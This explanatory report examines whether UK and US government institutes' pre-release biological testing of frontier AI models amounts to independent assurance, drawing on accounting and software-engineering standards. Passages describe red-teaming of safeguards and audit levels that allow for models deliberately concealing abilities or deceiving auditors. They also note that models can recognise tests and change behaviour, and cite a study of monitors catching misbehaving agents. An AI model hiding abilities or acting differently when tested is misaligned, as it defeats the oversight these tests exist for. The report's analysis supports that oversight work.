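# Does government biological testing of frontier AI models give independent assurance?

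## What do biological tests of AI models measure, and which governments run them?

Biological tests of AI models are meant to measure how much a general-purpose AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most capable systems, called frontier models, run these tests before releasing a new model. Some governments have also run tests since late 2023. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed CAISI to CAISSI in 2026.

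The tests respond to two worries. The first is that someone with modest scientific training might use a model to make a weapon that others have made before. Such a person can already find a good deal of information in a library but lacks the practical skill that laboratory workers learn from their supervisors, and a model that answers follow-up questions might supply some of it. The second is that a well-funded group that already employs scientists might use a model for a rare specialist's knowledge and design a weapon that nobody has made. These abilities are hard to separate from the ones honest biologists want. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag, a research lead at the testing company Scale AI, gave the example of making a protein, where the same process can yield a good material or a bad one.

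Since much of the relevant information is already in libraries, testers try to measure biological uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a weapon with the model than without it. UK AISI compared early language models with ordinary web search and reported in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that the two mostly gave users about the same level of information. The models may have had an advantage over search in some uses because they could coach people and troubleshoot for them, but they were also wrong often enough that a beginner might end up worse off. Those models are long out of date, but the finding explains why a model's knowledge is a poor guide to its uplift, which can in principle be negative.

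### The kinds of test

The methods differ in how closely they resemble a real person working with a model, and exams resemble this least. Testers ask the model questions with known answers, such as "which part of a plant cell captures sunlight?", and count how many it gets right. *Our First Year*, an account of UK AISI's first twelve months by Ilott, its director at the time, and Leung, its chief technology officer, describes asking a model hundreds of questions for "a quick read on its capabilities". Exams are cheap to run and the same questions work on every model, so they are good for tracking trends. For example, accuracy on UK AISI's 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Exams show much less about whether a person could act on the answers.

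Question sets also become less useful once models have trained on them. Models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop, meaning that they score well on questions they have met in training without being any better at the subject. His company therefore kept the 600 chemistry questions it built with CAISI away from the models before testing. In the tests that AISI (2024) described that May, staff recorded separately whether the model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed a set task. Without that separation, a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. For the same reason, testers who want to measure underlying ability prefer a helpful-only model, a version from which the developer has removed the refusals. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated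 Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, that consistent methods were "only beginning to emerge".

In a troubleshooting test, the tester describes an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a picture, and asks the model for the likely cause. For example, a school class might follow a protocol for extracting DNA from strawberries, see no strands at the end, and want to know which step to check. A model that does well has some of the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, and UK AISI saw a possible advantage over web search in this area. The tests are limited because an expert writes the questions, so each description is accurate and includes the detail that points to the cause. A real beginner may not notice that detail, or may get a good answer and carry it out badly.

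Testers can also give a whole task to an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a database to do long tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent might receive a public collection of bird genomes, write a program to compare them, and report which two species are the closest relatives. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included long virology tasks and shorter ones in computational biology, alongside knowledge questions, laboratory benchmarks and sessions with outside experts. Agent tasks test whether a model can plan, notice its own mistakes and keep working, but they cover only the work done on a computer.

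A low score on an agent task may also reflect poor preparation by the tester. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in an October 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Still, a failed test shows only the minimum a model can do, and two competent teams can get different scores from the same model.

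Companies and governments also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend hours with the model on a realistic scenario and then give a judgment. This tests things that no answer key covers, but the result depends on who the specialists were.

Uplift trials come closest to addressing the real question. They give the same tasks to people who have the model and people who do not. For example, two groups of beginners might each get a week in a teaching laboratory to grow a culture of baker's yeast to a set standard, one group with a model and the internet, the other with the internet alone. If 12 of 40 succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the measured uplift is ten percentage points, but with groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Larger groups cost more and take longer, and the model may be out of date before the results are in. Measured uplift also depends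 on the comparison. FedScoop explained uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, while UK AISI planned to compare models with existing tools such as internet search, a stricter standard that will usually give a smaller number.

Nor can any trial recruit real attackers or set the real task. Its volunteers work on safe substitutes, and the step from yeast to a weapon remains a matter of judgment. The US government has only just begun to standardise the method: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out as a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

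Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold when someone tries to get past them. Those protections come in layers, and Anthropic's plans of October 2024 listed limits on who gets access, filters that read requests and answers as they pass, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found tricks. A company could run a harmless version of the test by telling its model never to reveal a certain cake recipe, then paying people to get the recipe out of it by rephrasing, role play or automated prompts. The test would measure how much time and skill that takes. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that runs such tests, said the purpose is to get companies to strengthen their systems after each break-in. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one proves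 only that these testers did not find a way in within the time they had. Neither result shows how useful the protected knowledge would have been.

Capability tests therefore work best on a model with its safeguards off, while safeguard tests need the version customers will get. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with versions that have the safeguards off.

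### What developers do with the results

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Developers usually do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, numbers its thresholds and logs every change to them. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

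The policy has one threshold for each of the two worries. CB-1 concerns known weapons. As reproduced in the unofficial summary *CB Threat Models*, it covers a model that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and until May 2026 its wording centred on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called this a clarification and not a change of substance. Judging by the wording, the new threshold looks harder to reach.

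A developer can act on a capability threshold without proving that a model has crossed it. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy was then meant to guard against. The CB-1 classification has since become routine. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026 and gave the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

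The argument is now about CB-2. In its report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic put the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An exam score will not settle whether a model has reached CB-2. In an outside review of Anthropic's later verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out how much the CB-2 assessment depends on evaluations that people must run by hand. These are slow, and their results rest on expert opinion.

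The public learns of such verdicts mainly through the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gives results from pre-release tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and dangerous misbehaviour by the model. The card came out on 28 May, two days after the new wording of CB-2 took effect. The timing was not improper, and Anthropic announced the change, but the same company wrote the threshold, revised it, ran the tests and decided which side of the threshold its own model fell on.

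### The government testers

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It had two dozen researchers three months after its launch, and AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff. Some came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the New York Times found others from the intelligence agencies. Most technical staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but low compared with pay at AI companies.

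UK AISI is not a regulator. In 2024 it described itself as "a secondary check" and said that companies remain responsible for their own release decisions. Later that year Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that it had no regulatory power.

The American body has been renamed twice. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which fits the White House campaign described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to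 Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). Its published model assessments still use the name CAISI.

NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties beyond testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those affecting biosecurity, and signs voluntary agreements with developers. It must also act as industry's main point of contact in government, assess foreign AI systems, and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These duties make it partly an advocate for the industry it tests.

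The US centre has little money and, at present, no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The £360 million often quoted for the British institute must therefore cover several years. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but while he was still completing the paperwork it replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. In November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, and two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's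 officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Congress has so far given the centre little protection against such changes. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At that point the centre existed at the executive's discretion. Like its British counterpart, it is not a regulator, and companies deal with it by agreement.

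Much of the American government's knowledge of biological weapons lies outside the Commerce Department, so CAISI convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Through the taskforce, officials from across government can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback. CAISI is also tasked with working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to design and run tests, some of which can take place in classified settings.

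Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, though the British and American ones have the longest record with frontier models. By the time any of these institutes reports on a new model, the developer has usually run its own exams, agent tasks and expert sessions, and sometimes trials with people, and has judged the results against its own threshold.

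## What would make a government test independent assurance?

A government's test results add most to a developer's own when readers can rely on them without trusting the developer. Two older professions have worked out what this requires. Accountants had to define assurance because investors and lenders rely on figures they cannot check, and software engineers had to define independence because programmers tend to miss their own mistakes.

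### What accountants mean by assurance

The accountants' definition comes from IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. (IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

The owner of an office block states that its lift is safe, and the passengers want to rely on that statement but cannot examine the brakes. An inspector measures the brakes against published limits, gathers enough evidence to decide, and writes a conclusion that the passengers can read. In the standard's terms, the owner is the responsible party, the passengers are the intended users, the inspector is the practitioner and the published limits are the criteria. The inspection is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the owner. If the inspector only advises the owner, IAASB treats that as consulting, which is a different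 kind of work.

In what the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) calls a direct engagement, the assurance provider takes the measurements. In an attestation engagement, the party being assessed takes them and the provider checks the results for significant errors. Government institutes mostly run their own tests on a model, so their work is closer to a direct engagement. Readers who see an institute's name in a system card may assume that officials also checked the card, which would be a separate attestation engagement.

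There are two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the inspector gives a positive opinion, such as that the brakes meet the limits. With limited assurance, the inspector does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest that the owner's statement is wrong. A clean result from a few weeks of probing a model fits limited assurance much better, because the testers may have missed something.

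The standard also sets conditions for accepting work, listed in full in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the same text. The practitioner must be independent, expect to get the necessary evidence, and put the conclusion in a written report. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. If a condition is not met and cannot be fixed, the practitioner may not accept the work as assurance unless the law requires it, and even then may not cite the standard in the report. The same refusal applies if the client restricts the work so much that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion. The standard does not exclude governments, because its definitions include public-sector equivalents of an audit firm.

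Biological testing relies heavily on hired specialists. Under the accountants' rules, a practitioner who uses an outside expert must ask about interests and relationships that might threaten the expert's objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended its provisions on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

People often swap assurance for neighbouring words that support different conclusions:

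| Word | With the lift | What a passenger can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An engineer loads the lift with 600 kg and the brakes hold. | The brakes held that load on that day. |
| Audit | A qualified outsider works through the owner's records, equipment and claims. | Someone competent has looked at how the owner runs the lift, as well as at the lift. |
| Assurance | The inspector states in writing, with a level of confidence, whether the lift meets the published limits. | The lift probably meets those limits, if the inspector says so. |
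| Certification | A recognised body issues a certificate with an expiry date. | The lift met the standard when the body issued the certificate. |
| Regulation | The law bans lifts without a valid certificate, and an authority can shut them down. | An owner who breaks the rules risks a penalty, though perhaps nobody has checked this lift yet. |

A government institute is testing a model when it measures what the model knows about biology. That testing becomes assurance if the institute also defines a satisfactory result, reaches a conclusion and shares that conclusion with people outside the company.

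### What engineers mean by independence

In software engineering, independent verification and validation means that a separate team checks that a program meets its specification and does what its users need. An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a software standard from the engineers' professional body, defines the practice (IEEE, 2005). The current edition also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025).

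The definition has three parts. Technical independence means the checkers use their own methods and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe independence broadly as freedom to work "without interference or restraint". They also warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers into cutting independent checks when large software changes require more of them. Model launches involve much the same conditions.

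Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government guideline, applies these requirements at every stage from design to maintenance. Pre-deployment testing covers only a late part of that process. NASA's software handbook gives the goal of IV&V as "independent assurance conclusions" based on objective evidence, a phrase that combines the engineers' term with the accountants'.

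A test can have some of the three kinds of independence without the others. Suppose a university laboratory has a public grant and its own question set, but a company sends it the model four days before launch. The laboratory controls its money and methods but not its schedule. A consultancy with six months and a free choice of methods lacks financial independence if the developer pays it.

Financial independence is the easiest kind for governments to achieve, since taxpayers fund both UK AISI and CAISI. But neither institute can compel a company to provide a model, so each depends on companies' goodwill for access to future models. That gives both institutes a reason to avoid offending companies, even though the companies don't pay them.

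IEEE's three kinds of independence also cover only the tester's relationship with the developer. They leave out pressure from the tester's own government, which may want a successful AI industry. An institute could be fully independent of Anthropic or OpenAI and still have a minister who would prefer favorable results. This is a practical concern because CAISI's official duties include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

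### How AI researchers apply these ideas

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to bring assurance to AI. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. It defines an audit as including both, with access to non-public information. According to the paper, nobody was doing frontier AI auditing in this full sense as of December 2025. Several contributors work for groups that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside auditors.

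They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels the auditor takes less on trust:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
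| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's workings, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

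The last two dates are based on the assumption that heavy investment would start soon, and the costs are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1 and the most advanced few to aim for AAL-2 soon.

A government test that runs for a few weeks on several versions of a model most resembles AAL-1. If the testers examine only the model, the test covers only part of that level, because an AAL-1 auditor also reviews company documents and interviews key staff about who makes decisions. Ten audits at the next level, AAL-2, would use all of CAISI's $10 million annual budget, though those audits would cover more risks than biology.

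The levels depend on the idea that an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company's overall risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. This can happen in biological testing if, for instance, the auditor studies the public chatbot while selected customers get a version with fewer restrictions, or if the company loosens a filter a month after the test. In both cases the published finding is still accurate about what was tested, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

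Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) pay more attention to independence in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Drawing on earlier studies of audits, they report that many supposedly external assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Such arrangements also favour fast, numerical tests over slower investigations. A government institute avoids the payment problem but may still share the others, depending on its agreement with the company.

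The same paper sorts unsolved problems by type. It puts how deep an outside assessor's access should be under "lack of consensus", meaning experts do not yet know the right answer. It puts independent assessment under shortcomings in implementation, meaning people broadly agree on what it requires but have not done it. So the immaturity of AI science is a weak excuse for a tester's lack of independence.

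*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after California's governor asked for expert advice in September 2024, argues for third-party testing. It lists three advantages over testing by a company's own staff and contractors. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. They also come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

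This case applies only partly to a government institute. UK AISI's staff cannot match thousands of volunteers, and some used to work for the companies it tests. Its recruits from the intelligence agencies may know things about weapons that outside researchers do not. It has no commercial ties, but it tests under agreements with developers, which are ties of a kind. The California report's advice on disclosure is therefore useful for government tests too. It recommends telling the public how much time and access a tester had, whether the developer paid, and whether the tester was free to report what it found.

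### Seven questions to ask of a government test

The accountants' and engineers' requirements come down to seven questions that a reader can put to any test of a model's biological abilities.

1. Who pays the tester? The best answer is someone with no stake in the result. Public money largely settles this for government institutes, but hired experts may have ties to a developer. Free computing time or valued access can also work like payment.

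2. Who picks the model version? The tester should be able to ask for whichever version suits the test, with or without safeguards, and to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company released. Under AAL-2 the auditor makes that comparison, while under AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word.

3. Who sets the timing? A tester controls its timing if it can start early enough for the results to matter and carry on when it finds something odd. If the launch date is fixed before the model arrives, the developer has in effect decided how thorough the test can be.

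4. Who writes the tests? If the tester uses the developer's questions, it can catch slips in scoring but will inherit any flaw in the questions. Its own tests can expose both, provided that the developer has not seen them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent.

5. What counts as a pass? The tester should fix this before seeing the results. The ten-point gap in the imaginary yeast trial is reassuring if the tester had set the limit at twenty and alarming if the limit was five. With no limit set in advance, the tester or the developer can describe it either way.

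6. Who sees the result? Assurance needs readers outside the company. Full publication would be unwise in biology, since the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. But an institute can publish its scope, its standard and its conclusion while keeping the tasks secret, and give the full version to a regulator or a company's board. A developer's veto over publication would undo much of this, because readers could not tell whether they were seeing only the good news.

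7. What follows from a fail? An accountant's duty mostly ends with the report, so a test can provide assurance even if the tester has no power to stop a release. Somebody must be able to act on it, though. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation did, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. He finds all three in American regulation of medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall or withdraw a product's authorisation.

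The answers can differ from test to test, even within one institute, and a good answer to one question does not offset a bad answer to another. Ample public funding cannot make up for a week-long test on a version the developer chose, and the public cannot use a secret result even if the science behind it is excellent.

### Is an audit standard the right yardstick?

Some people will think this bar unfair because biological testing of AI has nothing comparable to the rules that the accounting profession spent decades writing. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a model's scores, that testers may fail to draw out its full ability, and that a capability score does not measure risk. Rost adds that recent models can recognise a test and change their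 behaviour.

On this view, a government institute is more like a research laboratory than an audit firm. It should explore, change its methods often and publish what it learns. If officials had to announce a pass mark now, they might lock in a bad measure and encourage companies to build models to satisfy it. Tests without a pass mark can still warn the government of a danger, which may be more useful than a certificate.

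This objection is strongest on the fifth question. Nobody yet knows how much measured uplift in a safe laboratory exercise would mean a serious increase in the risk of an attack, so any pass mark will be partly arbitrary. It also has some force on the fourth, because good biological tests are hard to write. But it hardly applies to the other five. Whatever the state of the science, an institute can say who chose the model version, how many days it had and whether the company could veto publication.

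An accountant who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give a conclusion. Accountants can also carry out agreed-upon procedures, in which they follow steps the parties have chosen and report what they found without offering assurance. A government institute could similarly list the tasks it ran and the scores, and state plainly that it has not judged whether the model is safe. That would suit a young science and make the report's limits clear to readers.

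Problems arise when readers take the testing to mean more than it does. *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's accountancy body, ICPAU, acknowledges that "assurance" in ordinary use can mean any work that gives its recipient confidence. Someone who feels safer because "the government tested it" is relying on assurance in that sense, whether or not the testing institute meant to give any. The California paper also warns that the public may mistake pre-deployment tests for safety assurances.

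An accountant's opinion may give users some comfort and still fall outside the IAASB's assurance standard if it meets four conditions. The opinion must be incidental to the job, any written report must be for named users only, those users must have agreed in writing that the work is not assurance, and the accountant must not present it as assurance. A private note from an institute to a developer could come close to meeting these conditions. Once the developer mentions the test in a public system card, the users are no longer limited to those named, and few of them will have agreed that the test is not assurance.

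## Who decides which models governments test, and how long do they get?

Developers mostly decide which models governments test, because each test before a release requires the company's consent. Since June 2026 the White House has also influenced the choice, and in the autumn it tried to keep new American models from British testers until American officials had tested them. The known testing windows run from a few days to about a month, which is long enough for exams and agent tasks but too short for most trials with people.

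### From promises to agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was a political promise, and each company could still choose which model to share, when and in what form.

The US institute announced the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend without creating legally enforceable duties. The institute expected to receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and it planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. It also had a memorandum with UK AISI, and the two institutes began testing some models together.

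On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST said the earlier partnerships had also changed to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say how. Meta, which also trains large models, does not appear in the announcement.

NIST made a few of the terms public. CAISI tests models with the safeguards reduced or removed, sometimes in classified settings, and can keep assessing a model after its release. The classified settings could matter a good deal for biology, because officials there can use questions based on secret knowledge of weapons. By the time NIST published these terms, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced, unreleased models.

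The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the tests. NIST did not say how many days CAISI gets, who chooses the version, or whether a developer can see the questions or stop CAISI from publishing a result. NIST also did not say what either side must do after a bad result, or how much notice a company must give before it withdraws.

NIST did not break down its figure of 40 evaluations by subject, so biology might account for most of them or only a few. Some may have taken place after the model's release, since the agreements allow that. The total might also count a two-day rerun of an old exam on an updated model the same as a month of work by specialists.

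UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in areas including chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American total is a count of evaluations rather than systems, so comparing the two does not show which institute has done more.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order was largely a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced two months earlier but kept from the public because it was so good at hacking.

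The order sets up a voluntary process. Officials build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyberattack abilities and choose a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for that decision while still working on a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can fix their defences early.

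The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers five still complies. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

The order gives officials no power to block a release. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

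The order does not mention biology. Its benchmark measures cyber ability, and officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency are in charge of the process. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. A specialised biology model, trained on genetic data and of little use to a hacker, would probably never become a covered model. Large general models are more likely to be covered, because they have tended to become strong in both cyber and biology.

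The details were left to a framework, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

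Press reports give mixed evidence on whether the framework covers biology. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test hacking ability, which fits the order. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI's existing work includes biosecurity. The order does not rule out biological tests, because it gives the government access to covered models and does not limit that access to cyber tests. But it does make access subject to conditions on use, which would be in the unpublished framework.

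For now, the safest reading is that a model's hacking ability decides whether the order applies, and that biological testing depends on CAISI's separate agreements. The framework may have combined the two, but the public cannot confirm this.

Two cases soon cast doubt on whether testing was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had cleared a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues from these cases that companies now need government permission in practice to release models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be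 Done* (2026) reached a similar view in June.

A legal analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not create a licensing system without Congress or an existing legal power, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The export controls did not test that argument directly, because the Commerce Department was applying existing controls to particular models. But they do show that the government behind the American testers can hurt a company in other ways. UK AISI has nothing comparable to use against an American developer.

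### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic sells its strongest models in two forms. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations Anthropic has vetted. UK AISI tested the Mythos line from early on. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for the first version, and in late July 2026 AISI was running cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safety filters off.

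Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time the company had left the institute out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on the same report, describes concern in the British government and inside the institute.

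UK AISI's staff could still use Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but that would have been a poor substitute in biology because Fable's safeguards hide much of the underlying model's knowledge.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model and aimed to secure American systems first. The official's explanation for the policy was "because they're American companies".

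If that is right, the policy would explain the Mythos 5.1 decision three weeks earlier, when Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

The stated reason for the request was computer security, but the request covered whole models. It would therefore also have delayed British biological tests, which nobody had publicly objected to.

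The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. Two days later, Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the framework's open questions.

British testing of Anthropic's models resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI study, published on 2 December, of a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The study also covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer UK AISI did not name.

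Those results, from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), are about how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving AI agent. The paper describes the work as part of the institute's pre-deployment testing since May. The results show that the institute had the right kind of access for biological tests, but not that it ran any.

If UK AISI had to wait until the day of the Telegraph's report, it had at most 29 days with Mythos 5.2 before the release. It may have had more time, because the administration could have changed its mind before the newspaper found out, or far less, because Anthropic may not have sent the model that day.

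### What testers can do in days, weeks and months

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes the institute's three-stage testing schedule, in which surprising or worrying results at one stage lead to the next.

The first stage consists of automated exams and simple agent tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. The second adds hand-made prompts, closer reading of the model's answers and some time with specialists, and takes one to two weeks. The third adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift trial, and takes several weeks. If "several" means three, all three stages together take from about a month to seven weeks or more.

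Automated testing can cover a lot in a few days. UK AISI made 122 attempts at two simulated corporate networks with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is about 17 attempts per model. Biological exams are probably quicker than these cyber tests, because a computer can ask and mark hundreds of questions in parallel.

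Testing that involves people is slow. Specialists have to book the time, and someone has to read the transcripts of long sessions. An uplift trial also needs volunteers, a laboratory and safety approval. A randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, reported in February 2026, used models from mid-2025.

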